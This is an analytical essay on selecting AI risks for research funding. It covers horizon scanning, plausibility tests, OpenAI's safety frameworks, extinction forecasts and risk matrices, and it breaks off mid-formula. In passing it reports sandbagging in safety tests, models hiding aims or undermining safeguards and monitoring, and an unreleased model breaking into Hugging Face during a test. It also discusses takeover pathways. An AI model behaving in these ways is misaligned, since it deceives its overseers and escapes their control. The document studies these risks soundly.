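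An issue qualifies if it is new, plausible and likely to matter a good deal if it happens. An old issue can also qualify if its scale or impact has changed dramatically, as a panel member explains in the Pew Charitable Trusts' *New conservation opportunities and obstacles in a new year* (2026).

Horizon scanning differs from ranking known risks by size because familiarity counts against an issue. When Saeri and colleagues asked experts to rate 24 AI risks by probability and severity, a familiar risk could rank first. *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014* used a scale on which 1000 meant poorly known and likely to have substantial effects. A score of 1 meant either that an issue was well known or that it was obscure and unlikely to matter, so climate change would score about the same as an obscure chemical that does almost no harm.

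### From 96 issues to 15

Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues describe the latest scan in *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*. Each of the 26 panel members, a mix of scientists, practitioners and policymakers, submitted two to five issues after consulting colleagues and contacts, roughly 700 people in all. The limit of five issues each caps the list at 130, however much is published that year, and the panel proposed 96.

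The organizers removed six issues about current shifts in funding and merged two pairs of duplicates, which left 88. Panel members then confidentially scored every issue from 1 to 1000 for its novelty and its potential impact over the next 5 to 10 years. The organizers converted the scores to ranks. If they had averaged the raw scores, a member who used the whole scale would have had far more influence than one who scored everything between 600 and 700.

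Before the next round, the organizers replaced one issue that raised ethical concerns and one that an earlier scan had covered. Three more counted as too well known because over 55% of the panel (at least 15 people) had heard of them. Members could ask to keep a familiar or low-ranked issue, and they kept one this way. After these changes, 35 issues remained.

Each member investigated four or five of the 35 issues, never their own, so about three people checked each one. In September 2025 the panel met, debated the issues one at a time and scored each again. The 15 with the highest median ranks became the published list. Sutherland and his colleagues call this a modified Delphi technique. In the Delphi method, experts give anonymous judgements over several rounds, see what the others think and may revise their answers.

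An issue needs little evidence to count as plausible. One of the final fifteen is that appetite-suppressing drugs might reduce the amount of pasture and cropland farmers need, if enough people take them for long enough. People on these drugs tend to eat less beef and processed food, which take a lot of land to produce. Studies support the change in diet, but nobody has yet documented a change in land use. Another issue on the list can already be observed. Drones in Ukraine trail fibre optic cables that their operators then abandon, and these may total 2,900 km for every kilometre of front line, enough to trap or kill animals.

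The panel kept 40% of its issues after the first scoring. In the earlier example of a foundation with 100 hours to spend, the staff kept only 10% after a quick look and usually dropped the most important risk at that stage. Keeping more issues takes the panel more time to investigate, but it makes a good issue more likely to survive an unlucky first score.

### What became of the first fifteen

*Ten years on* (Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues, 2019) followed up all 15 topics from the first scan in the scientific literature and the news media a decade later. Five, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, appeared to have attracted widespread attention and had widespread effects. Six had had moderate effects, one had had little effect, and three had not emerged. The review also found that awareness of most of the issues, and involvement in them, had grown among 12 conservation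 organizations.

Eleven of the 15 topics had at least moderate effects within a decade. Kemp, Adam and colleagues (2020) report in *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* that the conservation scans identified microplastics, cultivated meat and gene editing for invasive species about six years before they caught the public's attention. Sutherland is modest about the record, telling the student newspaper Marist Circle, in *Researchers Identify Top Biological Conservation Issues of 2024*, that the panel seemed "reasonably good" at pointing to issues people might want to think about.

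The record is hard to judge because the reviewers followed only the issues that the panel chose in 2009, not the ones it rejected. If the rejected issues went on to matter just as often, the scoring and debate added little to the original suggestions. Measuring success by coverage in journals and newspapers also favors the scan, because coverage shows how much attention a topic gets and the scan was itself an attempt to draw attention to it. Sutherland also led both the scans and the review.

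The 2026 scan includes a shorter look back at six issues from 2016. One was artificial superintelligence, which its authors say has since undergone "a rapid development". Their evidence, however, is that conservationists now use AI to identify species, process recordings and draw maps. The 2016 panel could be credited with seeing that AI would matter, though it may have been warning about something else.

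A second issue from 2016 was unregulated fishing in the central Arctic Ocean as the sea ice retreats. An international agreement that took effect in 2021 prevents it for at least 16 years. A reviewer who only checked whether the fishing happened would count the issue as a false alarm, even though the danger may have been real and the agreement may have worked. Sutherland and colleagues accept that they cannot tell whether naming an issue in a scan affected what happened to it.

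Mongabay's *15 forces that could reshape conservation in the next 10 years* (2025), a news report on the scan, argues that the scan's purpose is preparedness rather than accuracy. That aim is reasonable but harder to check than accuracy, because a reviewer would have to find out who prepared for an issue and whether they would have done so without the scan.

### Why misses are harder to count

False alarms are easy to find because the scanners published their lists. Anyone can look up 15 topics from the 2009 list and count the three that never emerged. Nobody has a corresponding list of the issues the panel should have included.

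Some of these misses would be issues that members submitted and then voted down, and a reviewer could find them in the old score sheets. Others never reached the panel. To count those, someone would have to separately list the developments that changed conservation over the decade, and the total would depend on how finely that person divided them. The reviewer would also have to decide which misses were fair to hold against the panel, since its members leave out well-known issues on purpose.

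This difference could distort the scans, because if reviewers count only false alarms, a panel can improve its record by choosing issues that are already clearly emerging. Its lists would then be more accurate but less useful. Three failures out of 15 are therefore acceptable for a panel looking for surprises, and a perfect score would have suggested that it was too cautious.

### Two scans of biotechnology

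*A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* (Wintle, Boehm and colleagues, 2017) applied the Sutherland procedure to biotechnology, and Kemp's team repeated the exercise three years later.

| Scan | Participants | Issues scored | Issues discussed | Final list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation, 2026 | 26 | 88 | 35 | 15 |
| Bioengineering, 2017 | 27 | 70 | 34 | 20 |
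| Bioengineering, 2020 | 38 | 83 | 41 | 20 |

The 2017 team set the level of detail before anyone submitted an issue. Broad issues usually score higher than narrow ones because they contain many smaller issues, but they are too vague to guide a decision. The organizers therefore sent everyone a single example written at five levels of detail. The broadest was research that people could use for both good and harm, and the narrowest was a particular symposium about a moratorium on experiments that give pathogens new abilities. Participants had to write their own issues at about the level of the middle version, which was the changing regulation of those experiments. Compilers who copy entries from other people's catalogues cannot do this, because the original authors have already chosen the level.

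Two or three people investigated each shortlisted issue before the workshop. They were generally not experts in it and had not proposed it. The person who had proposed it and anyone else who knew the field also joined the discussion, so an enthusiast had to convince colleagues who had read up on the subject and had no stake in it.

Wintle and colleagues' figures show low agreement among participants in the first round. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.15. The median correlation between two participants' rankings was 0.11, and only 23% of pairs agreed more than chance would easily explain. The team calls the agreement "substantial" and highly statistically significant, but the significance only shows that the agreement was not zero.

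Averaging helps a great deal, though. If n people's rankings correlate with one another at r on average, a standard formula gives the correlation to expect between their combined ranking and that of a second, similar panel:

n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The published figures cover 210 pairs, which means 21 people. With r = 0.11, the reliability of their combined ranking is about 0.7. One expert's ranking would be nearly useless for predicting another's, but the combined ranking of 21 experts is good enough to separate the top half of a list from the bottom half, with mistakes near the boundary. It isn't good enough to order the top issues. Wintle's team found little separating the top 20 issues and published them unranked, and Kemp and colleagues did the same.

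Both teams instead grouped the issues by when they expected them to become most relevant, and one of these forecasts soon proved wrong. In 2017, the participants predicted that adaptable technologies for fighting new pandemics would become most relevant more than ten years later. By May 2020, researchers were testing Covid-19 vaccines developed from platforms for influenza, SARS and Ebola. The panel had chosen an important subject but misjudged when it would be needed. A funder who had put off everything in the last group would have missed the chance to help.

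### Who is in the room

The 2020 list differed substantially from the 2017 one. Kemp's team gives three likely reasons: the 2020 scan used a broader definition of bioengineering, research had advanced, and 19 of the 38 participants were new. Everyone in the first scan worked in Britain or the United States, while the second drew people from 13 countries and included a higher proportion of social scientists.

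The comparison can't show how much each reason contributed. Only two of the 20 issues in the later scan would have fallen outside the earlier definition, so the change in definition alone explains little of the difference. To isolate the panel's effect, two separate groups would have to scan the same field in the same month, as seven teams once did with hazards at an ammonia plant.

Panel members don't simply vote for their own specialities. In the 2017 scan, more of them worked on food, agriculture and the environment than on health, yet health issues dominated the final list. Wintle's team suggests that this reflects how much society values health and how much money is invested in it. If so, a more varied panel might still share the priorities of the society its members come from.

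Practitioners mostly respond to this problem by recruiting more widely. *Horizon scanning for European wild pollinators identifies world-leading legislation* had 18 authors and contributors from industry, campaign groups, policy organizations and universities. The organizers balanced the group by gender, career stage and region. One expert later withdrew as an author because of a conflict of interest. Kemp's team admits that industry, policymakers and affected communities were still under-represented in its scan, and that most participants came from developed economies.

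Outsiders can also suggest issues. In the 2026 conservation scan, people who were not authors suggested five of the final fifteen issues, including the drone cables and the weight-loss drugs. But each panel member decides which outside suggestions to pass on. This first cut is large and, unlike the later ones, produces no scores.

### What novelty leaves out

The 2026 panel removed the six issues about funding because they were already happening and widely known, although its members considered the upheavals involved serious enough to discuss at length in their conclusion. Participants in the 2017 biotechnology scan left out extreme risks from small groups with malicious aims for the same reason. They also dropped some issues as too broad, and others, such as engineering nerve cells to connect better with computers, as too improbable or distant.

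Practitioners answer that they never set out to list the most important issues. Wintle's team says so explicitly, and stresses that the issues left off the final list were less suited to its aims, not less important. The team also concedes that distant and improbable issues can be good subjects for a scan, and suggests a separate exercise for them.

This is a fair answer to the criticism that scans rank badly, but a foundation that funded only the topics a scan selected would still neglect large, familiar problems. A panel of AI researchers would immediately reject unfair discrimination, however much harm it does, because most catalogues already list it.

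Novelty also depends on the audience. The 2026 list includes machine learning on tiny, low-power chips, which many engineers know well but few conservationists had heard of. A panel of AI safety researchers might leave out the risk that a model hides its aims because every panelist already knows about it, although most hospital managers who buy AI systems have never heard of it. Scanners therefore have to decide whom the list is for before they can judge what is new.

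Unfamiliar issues are also hard to score. Members give one number for both novelty and impact, and the less they know about an issue, the less able they are to judge its impact. They may instead reward a well-written summary, much as people think an event is more likely when it is described in more detail. The organizers ask separately whether people have heard of an issue. This identifies the familiar issues, but it doesn't show whether an unfamiliar one scored high because of its importance or its description. The investigations before the workshop are the main safeguard against this problem.

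Long lists also tire people, so someone who scores 88 issues may read the last twenty less carefully than the first. If everyone reads the issues in the same order, the same twenty get less attention. Sutherland's team randomly gave each member one of three differently ordered lists. Members still get tired, but their less careful reading is spread over more of the issues, so it does less to favour some over others.

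Critics of the Delphi method object more generally that it presents opinion as prediction, with false precision and too much confidence. Wintle's team agrees that trend analysis is likely to be more accurate when forecasters have past data and a precisely defined event. The team's scan had neither, and the realistic alternative to Delphi was an ordinary meeting, which studies have found produces worse forecasts. Kemp's team cites a review of a long-running Delphi study of the health sector, which was accurate on 14 of 18 issues. That is encouraging, but a single study in a different field is weak evidence of how well scanners would anticipate dangers from AI.

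### Scanning for AI issues, and scanning with AI

A panel of 27 conservation scientists and AI specialists used the same kind of procedure to narrow 104 ideas for using AI in conservation to 21. Most of the 21 were opportunities, such as better analysis of images and sound.

In *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026) divide the work differently, with AI agents producing a broad list of AI's possible risks to society and human experts judging them. The researchers start from the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people have the most power to shape a technology early in its development, when they know least about its consequences.

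Software can search more widely than a panel. *Horizon Scans can be accelerated using novel information retrieval and artificial intelligence* (2025) describes tools for sifting the huge volume of news and unpublished reports in which early signs tend to appear. *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* explains that its 14 experts used the older method because an automated search needs carefully chosen keywords, which a new issue may not have yet, and because experts know things that nobody has put online. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases* (2025) recommends using AI output to provoke discussion among experts, not to replace it.

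While preparing for the 2026 conservation scan's workshop, the organizers discovered that members had used generative AI to prepare two of the issues. The panel gave both extra scrutiny, and neither made the final fifteen. This is weak evidence against AI suggestions, since two issues picked at random from the 35 would both have been rejected about a third of the time.

The bigger concern is the number of suggestions. If each of the 26 members had asked a language model for 50 issues and submitted them all, the panel would have had 1,300 to score instead of 88. Members can safely use AI to add suggestions only if the organizers keep the limit of five per person, so that each member has to choose which of the generated issues to submit.

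### Starting again each year

Sutherland's conservation panel discards most of what it collects and starts again each year, and its long list has grown only slowly, from 81 issues for 2014 to 96 for 2026. The MIT repository more than doubled in its first sixteen months because its editors add new documents to the old ones.

A short list makes careful scoring possible. The summaries for the 2014 scan were about 200 words each, so a panel member could read 88 of them in a little over an hour. Similar summaries of every entry in the MIT repository would take about 23 hours to read, not counting the time needed to score or investigate them.

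Starting afresh also has a drawback, because issues don't carry over from one scan to the next. An issue that narrowly misses selection returns only if somebody submits it again, and one that is selected is normally ineligible afterwards, even if it gets steadily worse. Deep-sea mining came back in 2026 because the panel had a new aspect to consider, the possible collapse of microbial communities on the ocean floor. Researchers and others who want to track a known danger from year to year therefore need a standing list.

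A panel scanning for AI risks could search the MIT repository to check whether an issue is new, which would be a broader test than asking 26 people whether they have heard of it. Multi-agent risks would have passed this test in 2024, when none of the repository's documents had an entry in that subdomain.

A funder who wants to choose among known problems needs something other than a horizon scan. *Priority Questions and Horizon Scanning for Conservation* separates scans from projects that identify the research questions most important for policy, which need not be new. The Publications Office of the EU's *Research priorities for the long-term strategic research agenda for biodiversity* (2026) describes a very large project of the latter kind. An AI-assisted analysis of 87 sources identified over 8,000 research gaps, which an expert panel distilled into 127 questions. At the same ratio, the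 MIT repository would come down to about 27. The project also estimated that existing and planned EU-funded research substantially addressed only 27% of the 127 questions.

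## Deciding which risks are plausible enough to study

Horizon scanners can reasonably list a doubtful issue, since it takes up only one paragraph in a yearly article. A foundation that funds research on a risk may commit millions of dollars and several years of people's careers, so it needs a stricter test of plausibility. Philosophers debated such tests in the 2000s, mostly in connection with nanotechnology, and much of what they wrote applies to AI risk catalogues.

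### If and then

In *If and Then* (2007), philosopher of technology Alfred Nordmann criticized a pattern in writing about nanotechnology and human enhancement. Writers start with a condition, such as "if people could connect their brains to computers", move on to consequences that supposedly demand attention now, and end up treating the possibility as if it were already on its way. Nordmann argued that ethical concern is scarce and that people waste it on such futures while current technology gives them plenty to worry about.

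His argument assumes that attention is limited, that authors tend to lose track of the "if", and that time spent on remote scenarios would otherwise go to present problems. Attention is limited, and authors do lose track of the "if", which can make a scenario seem much more likely than it is. A scenario that depends on five developments in a row, each with an even chance once the earlier ones have happened, has a probability of about 3%.

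The assumption that studying speculative risks takes resources from present problems holds better for a foundation's budget than for researchers' time. The same dollar could pay for either kind of project. But a philosopher who stopped writing about brain implants might turn to free will instead of a present problem, and an engineer who tests models for deception couldn't easily take over a study of hiring discrimination.

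Rebecca Roache replied in *Ethics, Speculation, and Values* (2008) that people should direct their concern to whatever matters most, whether or not it is speculative. She also warned that a ban on speculation would leave scientists without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important work in ethics.

Roache's reply holds only if people can judge how much a remote possibility matters and early work on it will help. But estimates for remote risks are often little more than guesses, and the most alarming guess on a long list is probably too high. Early work is wasted if the technology turns out differently than researchers expected.

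Recent events in AI support Roache on timing, though. In April 2025, OpenAI judged in its *Preparedness Framework*, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, that even its most advanced models could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as cybersecurity. Less than seventeen months later, OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* that a new model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Anyone who had waited for the danger to come close would have had less time to study it than many research grants last. However, this is one case picked in hindsight, and many of the scenarios that worried people in 2007 are still remote.

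### When almost anything is possible

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson examined a related pattern, the mere possibility argument, in *Great Uncertainty about Small Things* (2004). In such an argument, someone draws a conclusion only from the fact that an action could have a certain result. The problem is that someone else can usually make the same kind of argument for the opposite conclusion. For example, one person could argue for stopping AI research because it might produce a system that destroys humanity, while another could argue for continuing it because it might lead to a discovery that saves humanity from a pandemic.

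Hansson does not reject all such arguments. He recommends looking for an opposing possibility with equal support, which would cancel out the first. If there is none, his reasons for taking the original possibility more seriously include that the technology is new, that its effects have no clear limit in space or time, and that it interferes with a complex system in balance.

An AI system that could copy itself between data centres would have all these features, while a chatbot that recommends a bad film would have at most the first. Many entries in AI risk catalogues have all of them to some degree, so Hansson's tests are more useful for removing trivial risks than for choosing among serious ones.

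The cancelling also matters less for research than for policy. If two opposite possibilities have equal support, a government has no reason to ban or promote a technology, but a foundation may still have a good reason to fund a study, because it could show that one possibility has better support.

### Tracing each step from hazard to harm

Pathway modelling breaks a possible risk into a series of claims that people can check. Analysts start with a hazard and list each event that must follow before it causes harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) does this for six risks, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and gradual loss of control.

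For gradual loss of control, the hazard is AI with general capabilities, the event is AI displacing human labour, and the consequence is people losing their autonomy. The steps in the table come from Chin's model, and the other columns give examples of ways to test them.

| Step | What to check | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| AI becomes capable of many kinds of paid work | Its performance on real jobs | Some work stays beyond it |
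| Organizations adopt it widely | The share of tasks that AI does | High costs, or customers who prefer people |
| People lose jobs that pay enough to live on | Employment and wages | New jobs replace the old ones |
| They can't afford basic needs | Incomes after taxes and benefits | Governments redistribute income |
| They lose their autonomy | How much say they have in work and politics | Voters keep their influence |

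This layout shows that the path depends on politics as well as technology, because people without jobs go hungry only if nobody supports them. Research on how governments could tax and share AI profits would therefore address this risk, though someone reading "loss of control" in a catalogue might think only of computer scientists. Chin likewise looks to later precautions, such as managing how society adopts AI, because acting early on this path is hard when most people want capable AI.

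Chin's historical precedent for this path is less convincing. In the Flash Crash of May 2010, one large sell order and the automated trading that followed wiped almost $1 trillion off the value of American shares. Traders had spent years handing work over to algorithms, so the case suggests that dependence can grow slowly and end in sudden failure. But prices rebounded within half an hour, and nobody lost autonomy.

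Pathway modelling can also reveal gaps. Chin could not specify what would start a war resulting from an AI race between countries, and wrote that it "could be triggered by any event". For a sudden takeover by a superintelligent AI, Chin used a fictional scenario, because people who worry about a takeover seldom describe the physical steps. They argue instead that catastrophe is the default result once such a system exists. This argument can be reasonable, since a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess grandmaster without predicting the moves. But researchers then have to test the assumptions about the system's abilities and goals.

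A risk can remain plausible after researchers refute one path to it. If ten independent paths each have a 3% chance of leading to harm, the chance that at least one does is about 26%. Chin models one scenario per risk and assigns no probabilities. Detail can also make a path seem more likely than it is, because each added step makes the story easier to imagine but less likely to happen exactly that way.

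### Screening rules for frontier AI

OpenAI requires a credible causal path too, as one of five criteria for the capabilities it tracks most closely:

- Plausible: someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: tests of the capability can closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
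- Net new: nobody could have caused the harm at that scale, at that cost or with those resources using the tools of about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or it is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

Three categories meet all five criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI also studies five "Research Categories" that don't meet the criteria, in case they become more dangerous. One is sandbagging, when a model behaves differently in safety tests than in real use.

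This version, from April 2025, still appears to be in force in December 2026. OpenAI had expected to update it before any model reached "Critical", the highest level in the framework. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it needed a broader approach and would revise the framework. Two weeks later, it rated its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity under the existing version.

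Companies voluntarily sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must assess four systemic risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. According to Chin, they choose among these other risks by considering traits such as whether a risk develops quickly, sets off other risks or is hard to reverse. The Code also makes pathway modelling part of the assessment.

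In May 2026, OpenAI published a second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with the Code and with California law. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The two frameworks treat several risks differently.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
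| Threshold for severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in one incident |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Covered |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research only | Covered, with threat models still in development |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Covered |
| AI self-improvement | Tracked | Covered under loss of control |
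| Models that replicate themselves or undermine safeguards | Research only | Covered under loss of control, with provisional risk levels |
| Manipulation | Left out | Covered, with an exploratory approach |

An AI-assisted attack that killed 200 people would therefore count as severe in the second document but not in the first. OpenAI's treatment of manipulation has changed even more. In 2025, the company removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework, saying that it did not meet the criteria and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. A year later, it included manipulation in the separate framework it wrote to comply with the law. OpenAI is still working out how to assess the risk, and it expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand.

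### Is leaving risks out a fault?

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi complains that OpenAI downgraded or excluded key risk areas in the 2025 version of the framework. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) measured that version's coverage against the 24 subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository.

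They found that OpenAI calls for some evaluation in three subdomains: cyberattacks and weapons, dangerous capabilities, and governance failure. It calls for some research in three more: AI pursuing its own goals, lack of capability or robustness, and competition between developers. The framework permits but does not call for evaluation of the other 18, which include every subdomain on discrimination, privacy and security, misinformation, and human-computer interaction.

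Even this count is generous in places. Coggins and colleagues include competition because OpenAI might relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable ones. This is a rule for responding to competition and involves little research into it.

OpenAI deliberately kept the list short, setting a high threshold so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size. It handles lesser harms elsewhere. Coggins and colleagues acknowledge that, outside the framework, the company tested its o3 and o4-mini models for bias, false output and other problems. The MIT team set out to collect every kind of risk, so OpenAI's coverage of only six of the 24 subdomains is not in itself a failure.

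Coggins and colleagues' objection to the criteria is harder to answer. They point out that a capability can cause severe harm even if it is not measurable, new or quick to act. A company deciding whether to release a model needs a test result, so it has a practical reason to require measurability. A research funder should often favor severe risks that nobody can yet measure, because a new test may help most there. OpenAI partly allows for this through its Research Categories, some of which it created for risks that need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously.

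Even a tracked risk may not get the treatment the framework describes. Coggins and colleagues emphasize that OpenAI's chief executive can overrule its safety advisers, and that the board can review his decisions but the framework does not guarantee a review.

### Can anyone estimate the chance of extinction?

OpenAI's criteria require a causal path but no numerical probability. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody can estimate the probability of human extinction caused by AI reliably enough to guide governments.

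A forecaster could try to justify a probability for an AI risk using past cases, known laws or personal judgement. Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents among similar drivers, but there are no past cases comparable to losing control of a superintelligent AI. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact from the frequency of small impacts and the laws of physics, but nobody has comparable laws for technological progress and politics. That leaves personal judgement, and in one forecasting tournament the median AI expert's estimate was about eight times that of the median forecasting specialist.

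Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record on other questions does not solve the problem. Suppose one forecaster always knows the true probability of an event, and a second does too but never gives a figure below 1%. The second would put a one-in-a-million danger at 1%. If the two forecast different sets of events, Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that detecting the second's error would take about a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring rule and about a trillion with another.

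These numbers are so high largely because the forecasters predict different events, so differences in luck can outweigh the small difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough under either rule, including about 1,000 on events with a true probability below 1%. That is still a lot of questions, and a good record on a thousand other rare events might be little evidence of skill at forecasting extinction from AI.

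Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the estimates are too high, partly because people who already worry about AI are more likely to go into AI safety research or forecasting. They conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development based on these estimates, and choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

A reader of the essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claim that restrictions would probably increase it, and a good policy should also help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor had partly addressed this objection in the essay by putting the burden of proof on those who want to limit people's freedom.

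In 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a test. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had not been monitoring the model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect experts to misjudge a new danger, but in this case the experts underestimated it.

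The incident also shows how researchers can gather some evidence without past extinctions to count. They can measure how often models break out of test environments, which is a step on many paths to loss of control, but they would still have no data on the later steps.

This dispute matters less for choosing what to study than for setting policy. Narayanan and Kapoor object only to using forecasts of extinction in public policy, not to academics making them. A study of how models escape from test environments restricts nobody's freedom, so a foundation could reasonably fund it on evidence too weak to justify a ban.

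### Small risks that weaken one another's safeguards

Screeners usually apply these tests to one risk at a time. Kasirzadeh argues that this can miss an accumulative existential catastrophe, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until one more shock causes a collapse it cannot recover from. In a decisive catastrophe, by contrast, a superintelligent AI causes the disaster abruptly.

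Her example is set in 2040. Fake content has made rational public debate almost impossible, criminals exploit household devices, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. Distrust and disinformation make it harder to restore order, governments can't coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

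Clemens showed that many small accident risks can add up to a large one, but adding up risks would not reveal the danger of disruptions that cause a collapse only in combination. Suppose a society can cope with any two of five disruptions in the same year but collapses if three or more occur. If each has an independent 10% chance of occurring in a given year, the chance of collapse is about 0.9% a year. If growing fragility makes each disruption three times as likely, the chance of collapse rises to about 16%, roughly 19 times as high. Someone who studied only disruptions that could cause a collapse by themselves would exclude all five.

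One objection is that past civilizations collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that modern societies are much more closely connected, as the rapid worldwide disruption from Covid-19 showed. But Covid-19 did not cause a global collapse, so it is also evidence of resilience.

She argues that the difficulty of predicting such complex effects is a reason to monitor them. Separate bodies would watch different sectors and share data, much as financial regulators watch for risks that spread between banks. She also proposes simulations to test the idea. However, nobody yet knows which thresholds to watch for, and her scenario relies on the kind of long "if and then" chain that Nordmann criticizes.

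Some of the harms in the scenario are also large. OpenAI already tracks the kind of cyberattack that starts the collapse, and the loss of 40% of jobs would be a crisis by itself. Screening would more likely remove the harms that make recovery difficult, such as the loss of trust.

Existing rules make some allowance for combinations. OpenAI considers the possibility that a model with both strong hacking skills and the ability to act alone for long periods might disable the monitoring that OpenAI relies on to control other risks. The EU Code treats a risk's tendency to set off other risks as a reason to select it.

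A foundation that checks risks in pairs, as nuclear engineers do with hazards, could also ask whether one risk would make the other harder to recover from. Mass surveillance might stay on the list for this reason, even if the staff thought it could never cause a catastrophe directly. Almost any two risks are connected somehow, so the staff would need to describe each step that links a pair, or they would end up keeping every entry.

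## Ranking risks by severity and likelihood

A foundation that has screened out the least plausible risks still has to rank the rest. Organizations often do this with a risk matrix, a table that assigns a priority level to each combination of likelihood and severity. The rows of a typical matrix run from rare to almost certain and the columns from minor to disastrous. Each cell is green for low priority, yellow for medium or red for high.

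Users need only two judgements for each risk. According to *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), people praise matrices most when they have little or no data, which is the usual situation with AI risks. The World Health Organization uses them for disease outbreaks and drinking water, as Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) note in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*

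### How a matrix can reverse a ranking

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) found that the priority levels in typical risk matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare the size of the risks in only a small fraction of randomly selected pairs of hazards, often less than 10%.

Suppose a company calls a likelihood low if it is under 50% and a loss low if it is under $50 million. Risks that are low on both get low priority, those that are high on both get high priority, and the rest get medium. A 1% chance of losing $1 million and a 49% chance of losing $49 million then both get low priority, although the expected loss from the second is about 2,400 times as large.

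A matrix can also put risks in the wrong order, as with these three invented risks from a company's chatbot.

| Risk | Likelihood | Loss | Priority | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It promises refunds the company doesn't owe | 70% | $5 million | Medium | $3.5 million |
| It leaks customers' records | 40% | $35 million | Low | $14 million |
| It gives advice that leads to a major lawsuit | 5% | $70 million | Medium | $3.5 million |

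The leak has four times the expected loss of either of the others but the lowest priority. The figures follow a pattern that Cox used, in which likelihood falls steadily as severity rises. With severity as a fraction of $100 million, the formula here is

likelihood = 0.75 − severity

Among risks that fit this formula, those rated medium priority have expected losses below $12.5 million, while those rated low priority have expected losses of at least $12.5 million. The matrix therefore puts every pair of one medium and one low risk in the wrong order, whereas a coin toss would get about half of them right.

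Vatanpour and colleagues point out that more severe accidents are often less likely, because people work hardest to prevent the worst ones. AI risks roughly follow this pattern too, since students use chatbots to plagiarize every day but nobody has yet used one to start a pandemic.

To see how much this matters, Vatanpour and colleagues used Canadian data from 1987 to 1996 to place 12 infections that people can catch from donated blood in a risk matrix. Likelihood and severity were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81). Even so, no infection rated low was a greater risk than one rated medium. Epstein-Barr virus, rated medium, scored 90 on likelihood times severity, while no infection rated low scored above 3. But the risks rated low differed by a factor of 1,000.

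A reversal appeared only after the researchers added four invented infections that fitted the trend in the data. They concluded that the problem was real but limited in practice, and that matrices should inform decisions but not determine them. The test was fairly gentle because the researchers had to assign the severity scores themselves, in powers of ten.

Better colouring prevents some errors. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* explains the rules Cox derived for a consistent matrix. For example, a red cell can't share an edge with a green one, because some risks in the green cell would then be larger than some in the red cell. For a three-by-three matrix with three colours, only one pattern follows all the rules. The left column and bottom row are green, the top right corner is red, and the other cells are yellow.

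A risk matrix that colors its whole bottom row green, for low risk, would be hard to accept for catastrophic risks. If the rows divide likelihood into equal thirds, a 30% chance of the worst outcome on the scale falls in that row. A foundation worried about AI-enabled pandemics would do better to write down a rough probability and a rough death toll for each risk. These numbers would be guesses, but so are the ratings in a matrix, and a guess of "2%" is easier to see and dispute than "unlikely".

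### When people multiply ratings

Some methods add a third factor to likelihood and severity, and the ranking can then depend on how people combine the scores. Rozell (2015), in *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats*, compares two imaginary biological weapons on accessibility, transmissibility and virulence. Each factor is scored from 1 to 6, where 3 and 4 count as medium and 5 and 6 as high. Weapon A scores 3, 3 and 6, and weapon B scores 4, 4 and 4.

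In words, A is medium, medium and high, so it looks worse than B, which is medium throughout. If analysts add the scores, the two tie at 12. If they multiply them, B comes first with 64 against 54. (Rozell gives the second figure as 36, a slip that doesn't change the order.)

Engineers met a similar problem in failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). For decades they ranked component failures by a risk priority number:

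risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

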